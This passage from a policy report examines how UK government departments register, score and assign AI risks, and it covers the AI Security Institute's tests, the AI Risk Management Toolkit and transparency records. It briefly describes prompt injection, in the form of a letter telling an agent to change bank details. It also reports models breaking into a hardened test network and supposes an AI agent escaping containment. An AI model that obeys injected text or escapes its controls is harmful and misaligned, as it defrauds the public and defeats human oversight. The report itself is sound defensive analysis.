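An owner could use these figures to set a starting level, but they quickly went out of date. The trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months means an eightfold increase, while 4.7 months means an increase of about 34-fold. The newer models also succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the measure was starting to become unreliable. An indicator that relies on one test can therefore stop working when the owner most needs it, so an entry should have a replacement ready.

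The institute does not see every risk, either, partly because companies give it access to their models voluntarily. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser to the institute, pointed out that some risks appear only after people start using a model, and said that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment.

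The register also needs reports from departments and companies about things that went wrong or nearly did. In October the Cabinet Office said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, but left the details for later. Until there is a reporting route, the central team will have good evidence about laboratory tests but much patchier evidence about real services.

### A warning that is hard to score

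On 30 November the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next. They told Burnham that this prospect had come much closer in recent months, and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said they were "highly uncertain", in a passage that Burnham read to MPs and that The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

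The business magazine Inc. Russia reported the figures behind the letter in more detail. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. Neither figure means that AI is developing new models on its own, and Anthropic had not seen a fully autonomous process that does this. But there is a danger even without full automation. If agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and any mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next model.

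The directors gave several reasons why they might be wrong. A shortage of computing power or of new training data could slow progress, and AI may remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data also came from the companies' internal estimates.

A national risk assessor would struggle to score this letter, because it contains no probability and describes no particular emergency, but it would fit easily into a central register with its likelihood listed as "unknown". The share of research tasks that AI mostly does itself would make a good warning indicator, perhaps with a threshold of 50%. The government would have to ask companies for that number regularly and find a way to check it. The entry would also need an owner other than the letter's recipient, because a Prime Minister has no time to review indicators every month.

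### When a test result should change a score

A result that the AI Security Institute published on 1 December is a good test case for a central risk register. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

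The low cost suggests that more criminals will try. Suppose the DWP official in the example had expected 10 serious attempts over two years, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success was then 18%, which scores 4. With 30 attempts, that chance rises to 45%, which scores 5, even if no single attempt is more likely to work. The test also suggests that each attempt may be more likely to work, but the size of that increase is harder to estimate.

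That is because the test differed from a real attack in several ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router fault gave them a better starting position than it intended. Most importantly for DWP, nobody was watching the network for intruders. But the models had no human help, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed. A reasonable official would raise the level before mitigation now. The level after mitigation depends on whether DWP's security staff could spot and stop such an attack. This test could not measure that, so the official should arrange another that does.

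Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, responded the same day. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that he advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to look again at risks they had already accepted. He also expects downloadable models to reach this level during 2027, which would trigger the first indicator in the example. Haigh added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His advice is a good reason to hold a review, but it does not oblige a department to do so, and the risk's owner still has to decide the new score.

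The institute cannot impose a score either. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explained that it does not approve or ban models, and DSIT said the trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations. The government does not appear to have published any rule for turning a test result into a new risk level.

A workable rule would separate judging the evidence from setting the risk level. The institute or the National Cyber Security Centre would declare that an indicator had crossed its threshold. The risk's owner would then have a few days to change the level or explain in writing why it should stay the same. Owners have some incentive to keep levels low, because a higher one brings awkward questions and extra costs, so the central team should be able to challenge them. If they still disagreed, the new AI Cabinet committee could decide. Ministers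 would also have to decide whether to accept a higher risk or pay to reduce it.

### How registers fail

A risk is most likely to lose its owner when a government reorganises. The usual sign is a register entry that names a dissolved body or "cross-government" as the owner. In its 2024 answer to an MP, DSIT referred to "relevant risk owning departments" without naming them. That was probably fine in a short reply, but the same omission would be a serious fault in the register.

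Scores that never change are harder to judge. The institute nearly halved its estimate of the cyber doubling time between November 2025 and February 2026, so if a cyber entry kept the same score throughout 2026, its owner should explain why. A risk can grow without changing its score, because each step on the scale is wide and 5 is the maximum, so the entry should also record the estimated percentage. If the percentage has not changed either, and each review repeats the last one's wording, the owner has probably only updated the date.

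Each action needs its own funding and somebody with the authority to spend it. Without funding, an action's deadline tends to slip at every review. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but that total does not show whether DWP can afford to replace an old system by January.

The worst failure is an up-to-date register that nobody uses. An auditor could detect this by taking a few recent decisions and asking whether the officials involved had consulted the relevant entries. Decisions to check include those that come out of the cyber review after the DWP attack and the National Cyber Action Plan that Burnham has promised for 9 December. If the officials who write that plan never consult the register, it is useful only to the central team that maintains it.

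### How much to publish

One argument for secrecy is that attackers could use what is published. An entry that lists DWP's unprotected systems would help criminals choose a target, and an exact threshold might show them how much activity they could get away with. Another argument is that companies share information voluntarily and may share less if they expect it to be published. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give a Commons committee the unredacted version of a report by METR on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, wrote that the missing details could help competitors, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work hard to verify.

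Secrecy also makes the register worse. Outside experts cannot correct entries they cannot see, and Wallich noted that slow security clearance can keep specialists who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified discussions. Secrecy may also keep the register from regulators and hospitals, which need to know about many of the same risks. If nobody outside government knows who owns a risk, the owner is under much less pressure to finish the work on time.

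The government can avoid most of this conflict by deciding field by field what to publish. The institute already does something similar, in that it publishes how often models succeed at dangerous tasks but withholds the details of the tasks. A public register could leave out named systems and suppliers, exact thresholds, intelligence and companies' confidential results. It could still briefly describe each risk and give the post responsible for it, its broad level, the date of the last review and whether the actions are funded and on schedule. The example above would lose little besides its list of weaknesses and its 5% threshold.

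A few risks may be too sensitive even to describe. The government could still publish how many such entries exist and which departments own them, without saying which department owns which. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker but would be more than DSIT told the MP who asked in 2024.

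## Assessing and recording the AI a department uses

A department can examine its own AI tools directly, which it cannot do with a criminal's model. The main guide to this work is the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026. It consists of guidance, a long list of questions, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard showing a project's overall risk. It applies the Orange Book, the government's general guide to managing risk, to AI projects from the first idea to retirement.

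Very little of it is compulsory. The government offers the toolkit as a starting point, and a team may keep its existing risk register if that holds the same information. The binding rules come from elsewhere:

| What a department does | Status |
|---|---|
| Obey data protection, equality and human rights law | Law |
| Publish a transparency record for certain tools | Government policy, but not law |
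| Identify, score and treat risks with the toolkit | Advice |
| Keep a central log of AI risks and share it | Advice |
| Look for hidden risks in how staff use a tool | Advice |

Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers in April 2026 that departments are "expected" to consider the risks of an AI system throughout its life. She listed guidance but did not name anyone who checks whether departments follow it.

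### The toolkit, step by step

The work starts with a team, ideally led by an AI governance officer, who runs the organisation's processes for using AI. The team includes data specialists, engineers, security staff, lawyers, people who know the service and people who will use the tool. Senior leaders set the direction and decide how much risk to accept. One person can hold several of these roles, as will be necessary in small public bodies. But the engineer who built a tool should not be the only judge of whether it works, and the toolkit recommends that people outside the project team test it.

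The team then lists everything that might go wrong, however unlikely, under nine headings: finance, law, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. For fairness, for example, the team considers whether any of the data could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. For redress, it works out how somebody could contest a result. For accountability, it has to identify one person who is ultimately accountable for the tool and its outputs.

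A risk can have several causes that need different remedies. A letter might reach the wrong office because the scan was poor, because the department reorganised after the model was trained, or because a tired clerk approved whatever the screen showed. The toolkit gives project teams little help with tracing causes. A central team is preparing common scenarios and mapping their causes. The government wants departments' logs partly so that this team knows which risks to map first.

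Next, the project team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two. Where there is no useful history, it can test the model, consult experts or run a trial. The scales look like those in the National Security Risk Assessment but mean something quite different:

| Score | Likelihood in the toolkit | Likelihood in the national assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 0.2% |
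| 2 | 5–20% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 20–50% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 50–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 25% |

A risk with a 30% chance of happening scores 3 in the toolkit and 5 in the national assessment. The impact scales differ much more. The toolkit calls a loss of more than £1 million "catastrophic", while an impact score of 3 in the national assessment can mean hundreds of millions of pounds. Officials who copy a project's scores into a central register without converting them will therefore get meaningless results. The toolkit's likelihood scale also has no time period, so a team has to choose one and write it down.

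Multiplying likelihood by impact can give very different risks the same score. A trivial fault that happens every day scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a disaster with a 3% chance scores 1 × 5 = 5. Leaders who see only the product can't tell which risk they are accepting.

### Setting a risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has decided to accept. The toolkit has five levels, from averse to eager, and describes each of them separately for every heading. A department can therefore be open to financial risk and averse to unfairness. The government recommends that the departmental board sign off the levels, and concedes that setting them is the hardest part of the process. Two of the headings show how the levels differ:

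| Level | Legal challenge | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | No project with any chance of a challenge | None |
| Minimal | No chance of a significant challenge | Minimal, if the project is essential |
| Cautious | Little chance that a challenge succeeds | Little, if the project brings some benefit |
| Open | Challenges possible, but the department would probably win | Managed down to an acceptable level |
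| Eager | A successful challenge is likely, but the benefits are exceptional | Possible, with controls |

At the eager level for legal risk, a department goes ahead even though a court would probably rule against it. This is odd, because an accounting officer could hardly approve such a project without a written direction from the minister. At the eager level for technical robustness, a department puts fast delivery ahead of secure design from the start, which looks unwise after the November attack on DWP. Departments are supposed to adapt these examples, and a board would do well to rewrite both.

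The descriptions also contain no numbers. "Little" financial loss could mean £5,000 to one team and £500,000 to another, so a board that picks "cautious" still hasn't decided how much loss it will accept.

### Choosing a treatment and logging it

If a risk exceeds the risk appetite, the team can avoid it by dropping the project or switching off the tool, limit it with measures such as testing, transfer some of it to a supplier, or accept it. The toolkit also recommends a response plan, because reacting quickly can greatly reduce the harm.

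The government "encourages" departments to keep a central log and share it with the Government Digital Service and a central AI risk team. The log should contain each risk, its scores, the treatment and the owner. However, the September toolkit still places the risk team, apparently the Central AI Risk Function, in DSIT, which has been dissolved, so departments must find out where the team is now before they can share the log with it.

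### Risks that a technical check misses

A model can pass every technical test and still do harm because of how people use it. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) deals with this problem. It grew out of work on Assist, a writing tool for government communications staff in more than 200 organisations, and groups the risks into six categories:

| Category | Example for a tool that sorts letters |
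|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Staff approve the model's choices without reading the letter |
| Task-tool mismatch | A manager starts using the tool to decide which letters are urgent |
| Perceptions and emotions | Staff fear for their jobs and avoid the tool |
| Workflow | The easy letters disappear and staff spend all day on upsetting ones |
| Ethics | Letters in poor English go astray more often |
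| Human connection and overreliance | Nobody remembers how to sort letters when the tool fails |

The letter examples are illustrative, but Government Communications describes similar cases. In one, a manager uses AI to score job applications. Her organisation requires her to check the scores, but the training is optional and each score comes with a plausible explanation. She changes none of the scores. If every manager does the same, a biased model could decide who gets an interview even though a person formally approves each score.

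Government Communications argues that human review, often treated as the answer to unreliable AI, frequently fails. It cites research on judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations and usually made matters worse. Courtrooms differ a good deal from post rooms, but in both, a useful reviewer probably needs relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to disagree.

Time is the easiest of these to assess. If a department receives 200,000 letters a year and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the work takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the department pays for only half a job, the reviewer has 15 seconds per letter. The department should find out how many errors a reviewer catches in that time before it counts the review as a safeguard.

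The two government toolkits differ on warnings. One way to transfer risk in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is to tell users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must verify them. Government Communications calls this the "may contain nuts" approach and thinks it is unlikely to work alone, since few people read such notices. Its view is more convincing, because a disclaimer may help the department blame a clerk afterwards but does little for the person whose letter went missing.

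For Assist, the team listed more than 100 possible risks and chose 33 priorities based on how likely and how severe each risk was. Each member monitored one category of risk, and the team met for 45 minutes every fortnight to review the risks. This process needs few resources, and any department could copy it. But it suits tools that people use directly better than automated systems that run in the background, so it is less useful for AI agents.

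### A worked example: sorting letters

Suppose a department uses a model to sort 200,000 letters a year, and the model sends 2% of them, or 4,000, to the wrong team. Staff checks catch three quarters of these errors, leaving 1,000 uncaught each year.

A department cannot decide whether to use the tool from the number of errors alone, because a wrongly routed letter might cause a day's delay or make somebody lose their right to appeal. For simplicity, the table expresses all the harm, including harm to the public, in pounds and uses the toolkit's impact scale for financial loss.

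| Average harm per error | Yearly harm with checks (1,000 errors) | Yearly harm without checks (4,000 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| £5: a colleague forwards the letter | £5,000 (impact 1) | £20,000 (impact 2) |
| £40: a delay and a second phone call | £40,000 (impact 2) | £160,000 (impact 3) |
| £300: a late payment and a complaint | £300,000 (impact 4) | £1.2 million (impact 5) |
| £2,000: a missed appeal deadline | £2 million (impact 5) | £8 million (impact 5) |

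The likelihood is 5 in every row because a tool with this error rate is almost certain to misroute letters every year. In the last row, the checks prevent £6 million of harm but do not change the score, because the harm is above the top of the scale with or without them. A board should therefore see the estimate in pounds as well as the score.

Suppose the tool saves £100,000 a year after paying for the checks. If the average error does £40 of harm, the department gains a net £60,000 a year. A cautious board could reasonably approve that. A board with a minimal risk appetite would approve it only if the project were essential, and an averse board would refuse.

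At £300 per error, the harm is three times the saving, which is unacceptable at any level of risk appetite. The department could instead spend an extra £30,000 a year on better checks. If that raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 95%, only 200 letters would go astray, doing £60,000 of harm, and the department would gain £10,000 overall. An open board might go ahead in the hope that the model improves, but a cautious one would probably decide that such a small gain isn't worth the risk.

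At £2,000 per error, even 200 errors would cause £400,000 of harm. The sensible treatment is to have people sort anything that looks like an appeal and use the model for the rest. The team would then need to test how often the model fails to recognise an appeal, because those errors would still cause the most harm.

The department should also compare the tool with what it replaces. If clerks used to misroute 1% of letters, or 2,000 a year, and nobody checked their work, the model with checks halves that number. A risk-averse board that rejects the tool would be choosing more errors, perhaps without realising it.

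An average can also hide unfairness. Suppose one letter in ten is handwritten, and the model misroutes 11% of handwritten letters but only 1% of typed ones. The overall error rate is still 2% (2,200 handwritten and 1,800 typed letters), but more than half of the errors fall on a tenth of the letters, many of which may come from older people. A department with an open appetite for financial loss and a minimal appetite for unfairness could accept the overall error rate and still have to reject the tool.

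Finally, the estimate depends on staff continuing to check properly. If they come to trust the model and catch only half of its errors, 2,000 letters will go astray instead of 1,000. A technical test would not detect this problem because the model's accuracy would not have changed. A manager could detect it by mixing letters with known errors into the pile and counting how many the staff catch.

### When the tool is an agent

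An agent might read the letter, update the person's record and send a reply without anyone reviewing its work. If each of those three steps goes wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, about 5.9% of letters will involve at least one mistake (1 − 0.98³). That is nearly 11,800 letters a year, compared with 1,000 when the sorting tool was used with checks.

The errors also become more serious. A colleague can forward a misplaced letter, but an agent that wrongly closes a claim may stop somebody's payments before anyone notices. Even at £40 per error, the yearly harm would be about £470,000, so a cautious board should not treat its approval of the sorting tool as approval of the agent.

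Using an agent also changes the security risks. A letter could contain text written to manipulate the agent, such as an instruction to change the sender's bank details. The toolkit lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the security risks for which a board should set a risk appetite. An attacker who manipulates a sorting tool might get a letter sent to the wrong team, but one who manipulates an agent with access to payment records could make money, and other people would copy the attack.

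The department can recover some of the lost protection by limiting what the agent may do. It could let the agent answer simple enquiries but hold any change to a payment until a person approves it. Staff could also check a random sample of 200 letters a week. They would expect to find about 4 letters with mistakes if the true error rate were 2%, and about 12 if it were 6%, so they would quickly notice a serious decline. Somebody on duty also needs the authority and the technical means to switch the agent off.

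The toolkit recommends tested procedures for deactivating a tool and carrying on without it, and these suit AI agents well. But neither the toolkit nor the guide to hidden risks covers agents separately, so a department that gives an agent power to act has to write that part of the assessment itself.

### The algorithmic transparency record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for telling the public how a public body uses an algorithmic tool. The term "algorithmic tool" covers AI, statistical models and other complex algorithms. The government first published the standard in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central government in February 2024.

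Each record has two tiers, as the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) explains. The first is a short summary for the general public. The second is for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies, and goes into much more detail:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Summary | Name, plain description and a contact address |
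| Responsibility | Organisation, team, senior responsible owner and any supplier |
| Purpose | What the tool does, its benefits, what it replaced and the alternatives |
| Decisions | How staff use the output, how many decisions it affects, training and appeals |
| Technology and data | Models, performance, datasets and access to them |
| Risks | Impact assessments, main risks and what the team has done about them |

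The "senior responsible owner" field helps readers trace responsibility by identifying who is accountable for the tool. The UK government's guidance for filling in the template, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), uses a fictional council as an example and lists the owner as a post, "Head of Education Division". Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, but getting it from a supplier can take longer.

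The duty applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public. Councils may publish records but do not have to. Police forces did not have to either, according to DSIT's 2024 *Response* to a freedom of information request.

These bodies must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect people. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) includes tools that only sort or score cases within a longer process. This requirement depends more on how a tool is used than on its technology. For example, a department that uses software to turn handwriting into text must publish a record if it uses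 the software on application forms, but not if it uses it on old archives. The department does not have to publish a record when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

The letter-sorting model would very probably need a record from the pilot onwards, because it processes what people send in and affects how quickly they get an answer. The Treasury has published a record for a similar system, its Correspondence Triage Automation Tool, which the UK government included when it announced a batch of records. The government emphasised in that announcement that trained staff remained responsible for the final decision when civil servants used such tools to decide more quickly, which would not be true of an agent that acted without review.

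### Exemptions

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act, so officials publish whatever they would release if somebody requested the full record. An anti-fraud team that feared criminals would learn to evade its tool could describe the data in general terms without naming the sources. A department should publish nothing only if it could not even confirm that the tool exists.

Suppliers often want to keep details confidential. The government's policy is that companies selling tools for use on the public should accept the openness a record requires, and that departments should make this clear when they invite bids. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, said in a parliamentary answer, *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), that suppliers must provide enough information for a record. A department that raises the matter only after signing the contract will have far less bargaining power.

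The guidance strongly recommends that departments write a record for internal use even when they cannot publish any of it. This is good advice, since the most secret tools have the fewest outsiders checking them for mistakes. But departments don't have to follow it, so the public cannot know how many unpublished records exist.

### Who checks

Each department has a single point of contact who maps its tools and makes sure records get written. The central transparency team checks each record before publication, but only for plain language and missing fields. The guidance states that this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". A published record therefore does not mean that anyone outside the department has tested whether the tool is accurate or fair.

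The government enforces the transparency duty mainly through its control of funding. It added the duty to its rules for digital spending in February 2025 (PublicTechnology, *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls*, 2025). A year later, Murray told Parliament that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool covered by the duty (*Government Departments*, 2026).

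The written rule is less strict. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that answers "no" must explain why, but its request is not automatically rejected. Teams in the spending process must describe their plans only if their request is rated high-risk or falls under the strictest level of assurance. The check may also miss tools that need no new money, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already has.

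The government can also take outside advice on its use of AI from a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel only advises, so it cannot replace an inspector, and a department cannot transfer ownership of a risk to it.

### What auditors and MPs found

For years the standard had little effect. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies for its March 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Of these, 32 had already deployed AI, but only 8 of those said they always or usually complied with the standard, and only 7 records were public.

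A year later the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine whether the government spends money well, found that the total had reached only 33 by January 2025. Its report, *Use of AI in Government*, warned that such slow progress could damage public trust. The committee also found old computer systems, poor data, a shortage of digital skills, and no systematic way for departments to learn from one another's pilots. These problems affect risk assessment, because a team without data specialists cannot do much of the work in the toolkit, and a department that never hears about another's failed pilot may well repeat it.

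Publication then sped up:

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The May figure comes from Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the July figure from another ministerial answer, Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the April total. The latest count is from *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project in which Tesseract collected every record it could find on the government's website. It found 136 records from 73 public bodies, none of which had more than six.

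In November 2025 Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36" records, although the total had passed 70 by July. He may have had an old briefing. In May the Government Digital Service had described a recent batch of 36 records, 26 from central government and 10 from elsewhere.

The government also set itself a deadline of December 2025 to publish records for all relevant tools in its departments. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the government met this deadline, but the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded arm's-length bodies. The government could therefore meet the target without publishing records for tools that departments had overlooked or introduced after March.

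This is progress on the committee's complaint about the number of records, but the share of government AI they cover is unknown because nobody has the total. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray pointed to the transparency records. Eleven days later, on 24 February 2026, he answered a question about how many AI tools were in live use by saying that departments were using a growing number, but that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" to count every one. He added that work under the government's AI action plan was improving the reporting.

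A count of records would not measure risk, because a tool that could do serious harm counts the same as one that could do little. The UK government's official collection, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a mortgage calculator, a fraud check on Universal Credit advances and tools that assess whether an offender is likely to commit another crime. A mistake in assessing an offender could do far more harm than a mistake in the mortgage calculator.

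A compulsory internal inventory would solve much of this. Departments could list every AI tool, including those outside the publication duty, with its owner, supplier, risk level and the date of its last assessment. Some other governments already require inventories. A minor tool needs only one line, which limits the work of listing hundreds of them, the main objection to an inventory. Without such a list, a minister who learns that a widely used model has a dangerous fault would have to ask every department whether it uses that model.

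### When the supplier changes the model

Many departments buy access to a model that runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model after the department has assessed it. The department still owns the risk because it chose to use the tool on the public, and its senior responsible owner remains accountable for the results whatever the contract says about compensation. If a person loses a benefit because of a faulty update, they will complain to the department, and the accounting officer may have to explain to MPs why the contract allowed the update.

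The supplier is responsible for meeting the terms of the contract, which may include giving notice of changes and fixing faults. The toolkit classes warranties and indemnities as a way to transfer risk, but they mostly transfer the financial cost. Long supply chains make even that difficult. A department might buy a letter-sorting service from a small British firm that rents its model from a large American one. The British firm can't promise a month's notice of a change unless the American firm has promised the same.

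An update can do harm even if it improves the model on average. Suppose a new version still misroutes 4,000 letters a year, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so staff catch only half of them. The number they miss would double to 2,000, and the supplier could truthfully report that accuracy had not changed.

The toolkit covers only part of this. It suggests that suppliers report known problems, that departments test what they buy and keep a backup, and that teams might reassess a tool when the underlying model changes. A department needs firmer contract terms for any tool that affects people's money or rights. The terms could require the supplier to give notice of every change, keep the old version available for a period and let the department go back to it.

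The owner can then test the new version before it goes live. For this test, the team could keep 5,000 old letters whose correct destinations it knows. A model with a 2% error rate would misroute about 100 of them, give or take 20 by chance, so 150 errors would be a clear warning. The team should also check whether staff still catch the mistakes, and whether the new version misroutes handwritten letters more often than the old one did.

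The department should also update the transparency record, since it includes the model's version and performance. The guidance recommends a review every few months, but a supplier might release several versions in that time. It would be better to update the record whenever a new version changes the tool's performance, its risks or the way staff review its output. If the tool's owner learns about a new version only because complaints have gone up, the department was not really managing the risk, even if its paperwork was complete when it bought the tool.

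## Choosing the department that leads on an AI risk

A department that buys an AI tool takes on the risks of using it. But nobody takes on the risk of an AI-assisted attack or an escaped AI agent this way, so someone has to assign it. In the UK, the Cabinet Office designates a lead government department for each type of national emergency. The Cabinet Office explained in *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) that all levels of government need "to be clear, in advance, which department will lead".

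### How the Cabinet Office picks a lead

The lead is usually the department that already makes policy on the risk and understands what an emergency would affect. The UK Treasury, for example, makes policy on financial services, so it leads if they stop working. The lead can change during an emergency as the work changes. According to the UK Government, the environment department leads the response to a flood in England, and the housing department leads the recovery. The devolved governments lead on subjects such as health in their own nations, so an AI failure that closed hospitals in England and Wales would have two leads.

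A lead has six duties. The last column applies them, for illustration, to an AI agent that escapes from a foreign company:

| Duty | What the lead does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Watches for new and changing risks | Tracks how often agents break out of tests |
| Assess | Writes scenarios and judges their likelihood and impact | Estimates how long officials would have to react |
| Prevent or reduce | Introduces measures that make the risk less likely or less severe | Presses developers for better containment |
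| Prepare | Writes plans and tests them in exercises | Rehearses a shutdown with cloud companies |
| Respond | Leads or coordinates the central response | Decides which services to disconnect |
| Recover | Leads any longer-term repair | Rebuilds systems that the agent may have altered |

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *The Lead Government Department and its role* dates from about 2004, but the Cabinet Office still publishes it beside the list of lead departments. Under this guidance, the lead department also accounts to Parliament for the emergency, leads on evidence to any later inquiry and negotiates with the Treasury for extra money. A senior official has to give assurance that the plans are adequate and have been tested.

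The guidance has three levels of response. At the lowest, the lead department's minister runs the response from the department's own offices. At the next, the department still leads, but from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. In a catastrophe, the Prime Minister or a chosen secretary of state takes over. A department could therefore spend years preparing for an AI emergency and then hand over control on the first day if the emergency were catastrophic. Its preparation would still matter, because it would be too late to write a plan once the emergency had begun.

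### A list from 2023

Since the Cabinet Office last updated its list of leads in August 2023, governments have dissolved or renamed departments that appear in 17 of the 46 entries. Most of these changes are harmless, because a reader can easily work out that the Department for Business and Trade has become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The four entries that give DSIT a role are a bigger problem, because its work went to several departments. For instance, the Cabinet Office did not explain in its fact sheet who now leads when satellite services fail.

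Responsibility for a risk can also move twice before anyone updates the published list. In December 2025, Starmer (2025), then Prime Minister, moved the overall lead on severe space weather from the energy department to DSIT. Seven months later DSIT no longer existed, and the list still reflects neither change.

In the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), part of its response to the Grenfell Tower inquiry, ministers promised new guidance, the "Lead Government Department Expectation Set", between October and December. There was no sign of it by early December. Its title suggests that it will explain how a lead department should behave, including how to look after people caught up in an emergency, so it may not change which department leads on which risk.

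The same progress report names a responsible department and official for several of the unfinished recommendations. The list of lead departments doesn't give any officials' names or posts. Adding a post to each entry would take little work and would let MPs know which official to ask about.

### Help with a chemical or biological weapon

Suppose terrorists used an AI model's instructions to make a nerve agent and released it in a British city. The Home Office leads on identifying, assessing, preventing and responding to attacks of this kind. The environment department leads the recovery in England, and leads throughout if the target is England's water supply.

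A biological attack is harder to assign, because doctors may see the first patients before anyone knows there was an attack. The health department leads on natural outbreaks and accidental leaks from laboratories, so it would probably lead until investigators found evidence of intent. The Home Office would then have to take over in the middle of an epidemic.

These entries cover the attack itself, but someone must also decide, much earlier, when a model gives too much help to people who want a weapon. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan, then a DSIT minister, replied that "a combination of" the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed these risks, including the thresholds. DSIT did not set thresholds in areas that other departments owned. He did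 not confirm that any threshold existed or explain which of the four departments would decide.

The AI Security Institute supplies much of the evidence. According to the UK Government's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the institute's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office and its scientists collaborate with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The institute measures dangers, but somebody else has to decide how much danger to accept. For example, AI multiplied novices' odds of writing workable virus instructions by 4.7 in the institute's tests, and somebody else has to decide whether that increase, or a tenfold one, is tolerable.

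There are good reasons to involve all four departments. The Home Office can judge how many people might misuse the help. The Ministry of Defence probably knows best how far written instructions take someone towards a working weapon, and the Foreign Office would have to deal with the governments of the developers' home countries. But a company that asks on Friday whether its model is safe to release on Monday needs a single answer, and no department clearly has the job of giving one. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, so the problem seems to have continued for at least ten months after Narayan's answer.

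### Disruption of financial services

The Treasury leads on disruption of financial services from identification to recovery, whether the cause is a cyber attack, faulty software or a failed supplier, and it would still lead if the cause were AI. Of the three risks traced here, this one has by far the clearest lead department.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). One of its worries was herd behaviour, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. If five banks use trading systems built on the same model, all five might react to a false news report by selling the same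 bonds within a minute, even if each bank's system looked safe when tested alone.

Regulators could look for this problem with a stress test, in which they describe a shock and work out how firms would cope. The Bank and the FCA did not run any AI-specific tests of cyber attacks or market shocks, and the committee wanted them to start.

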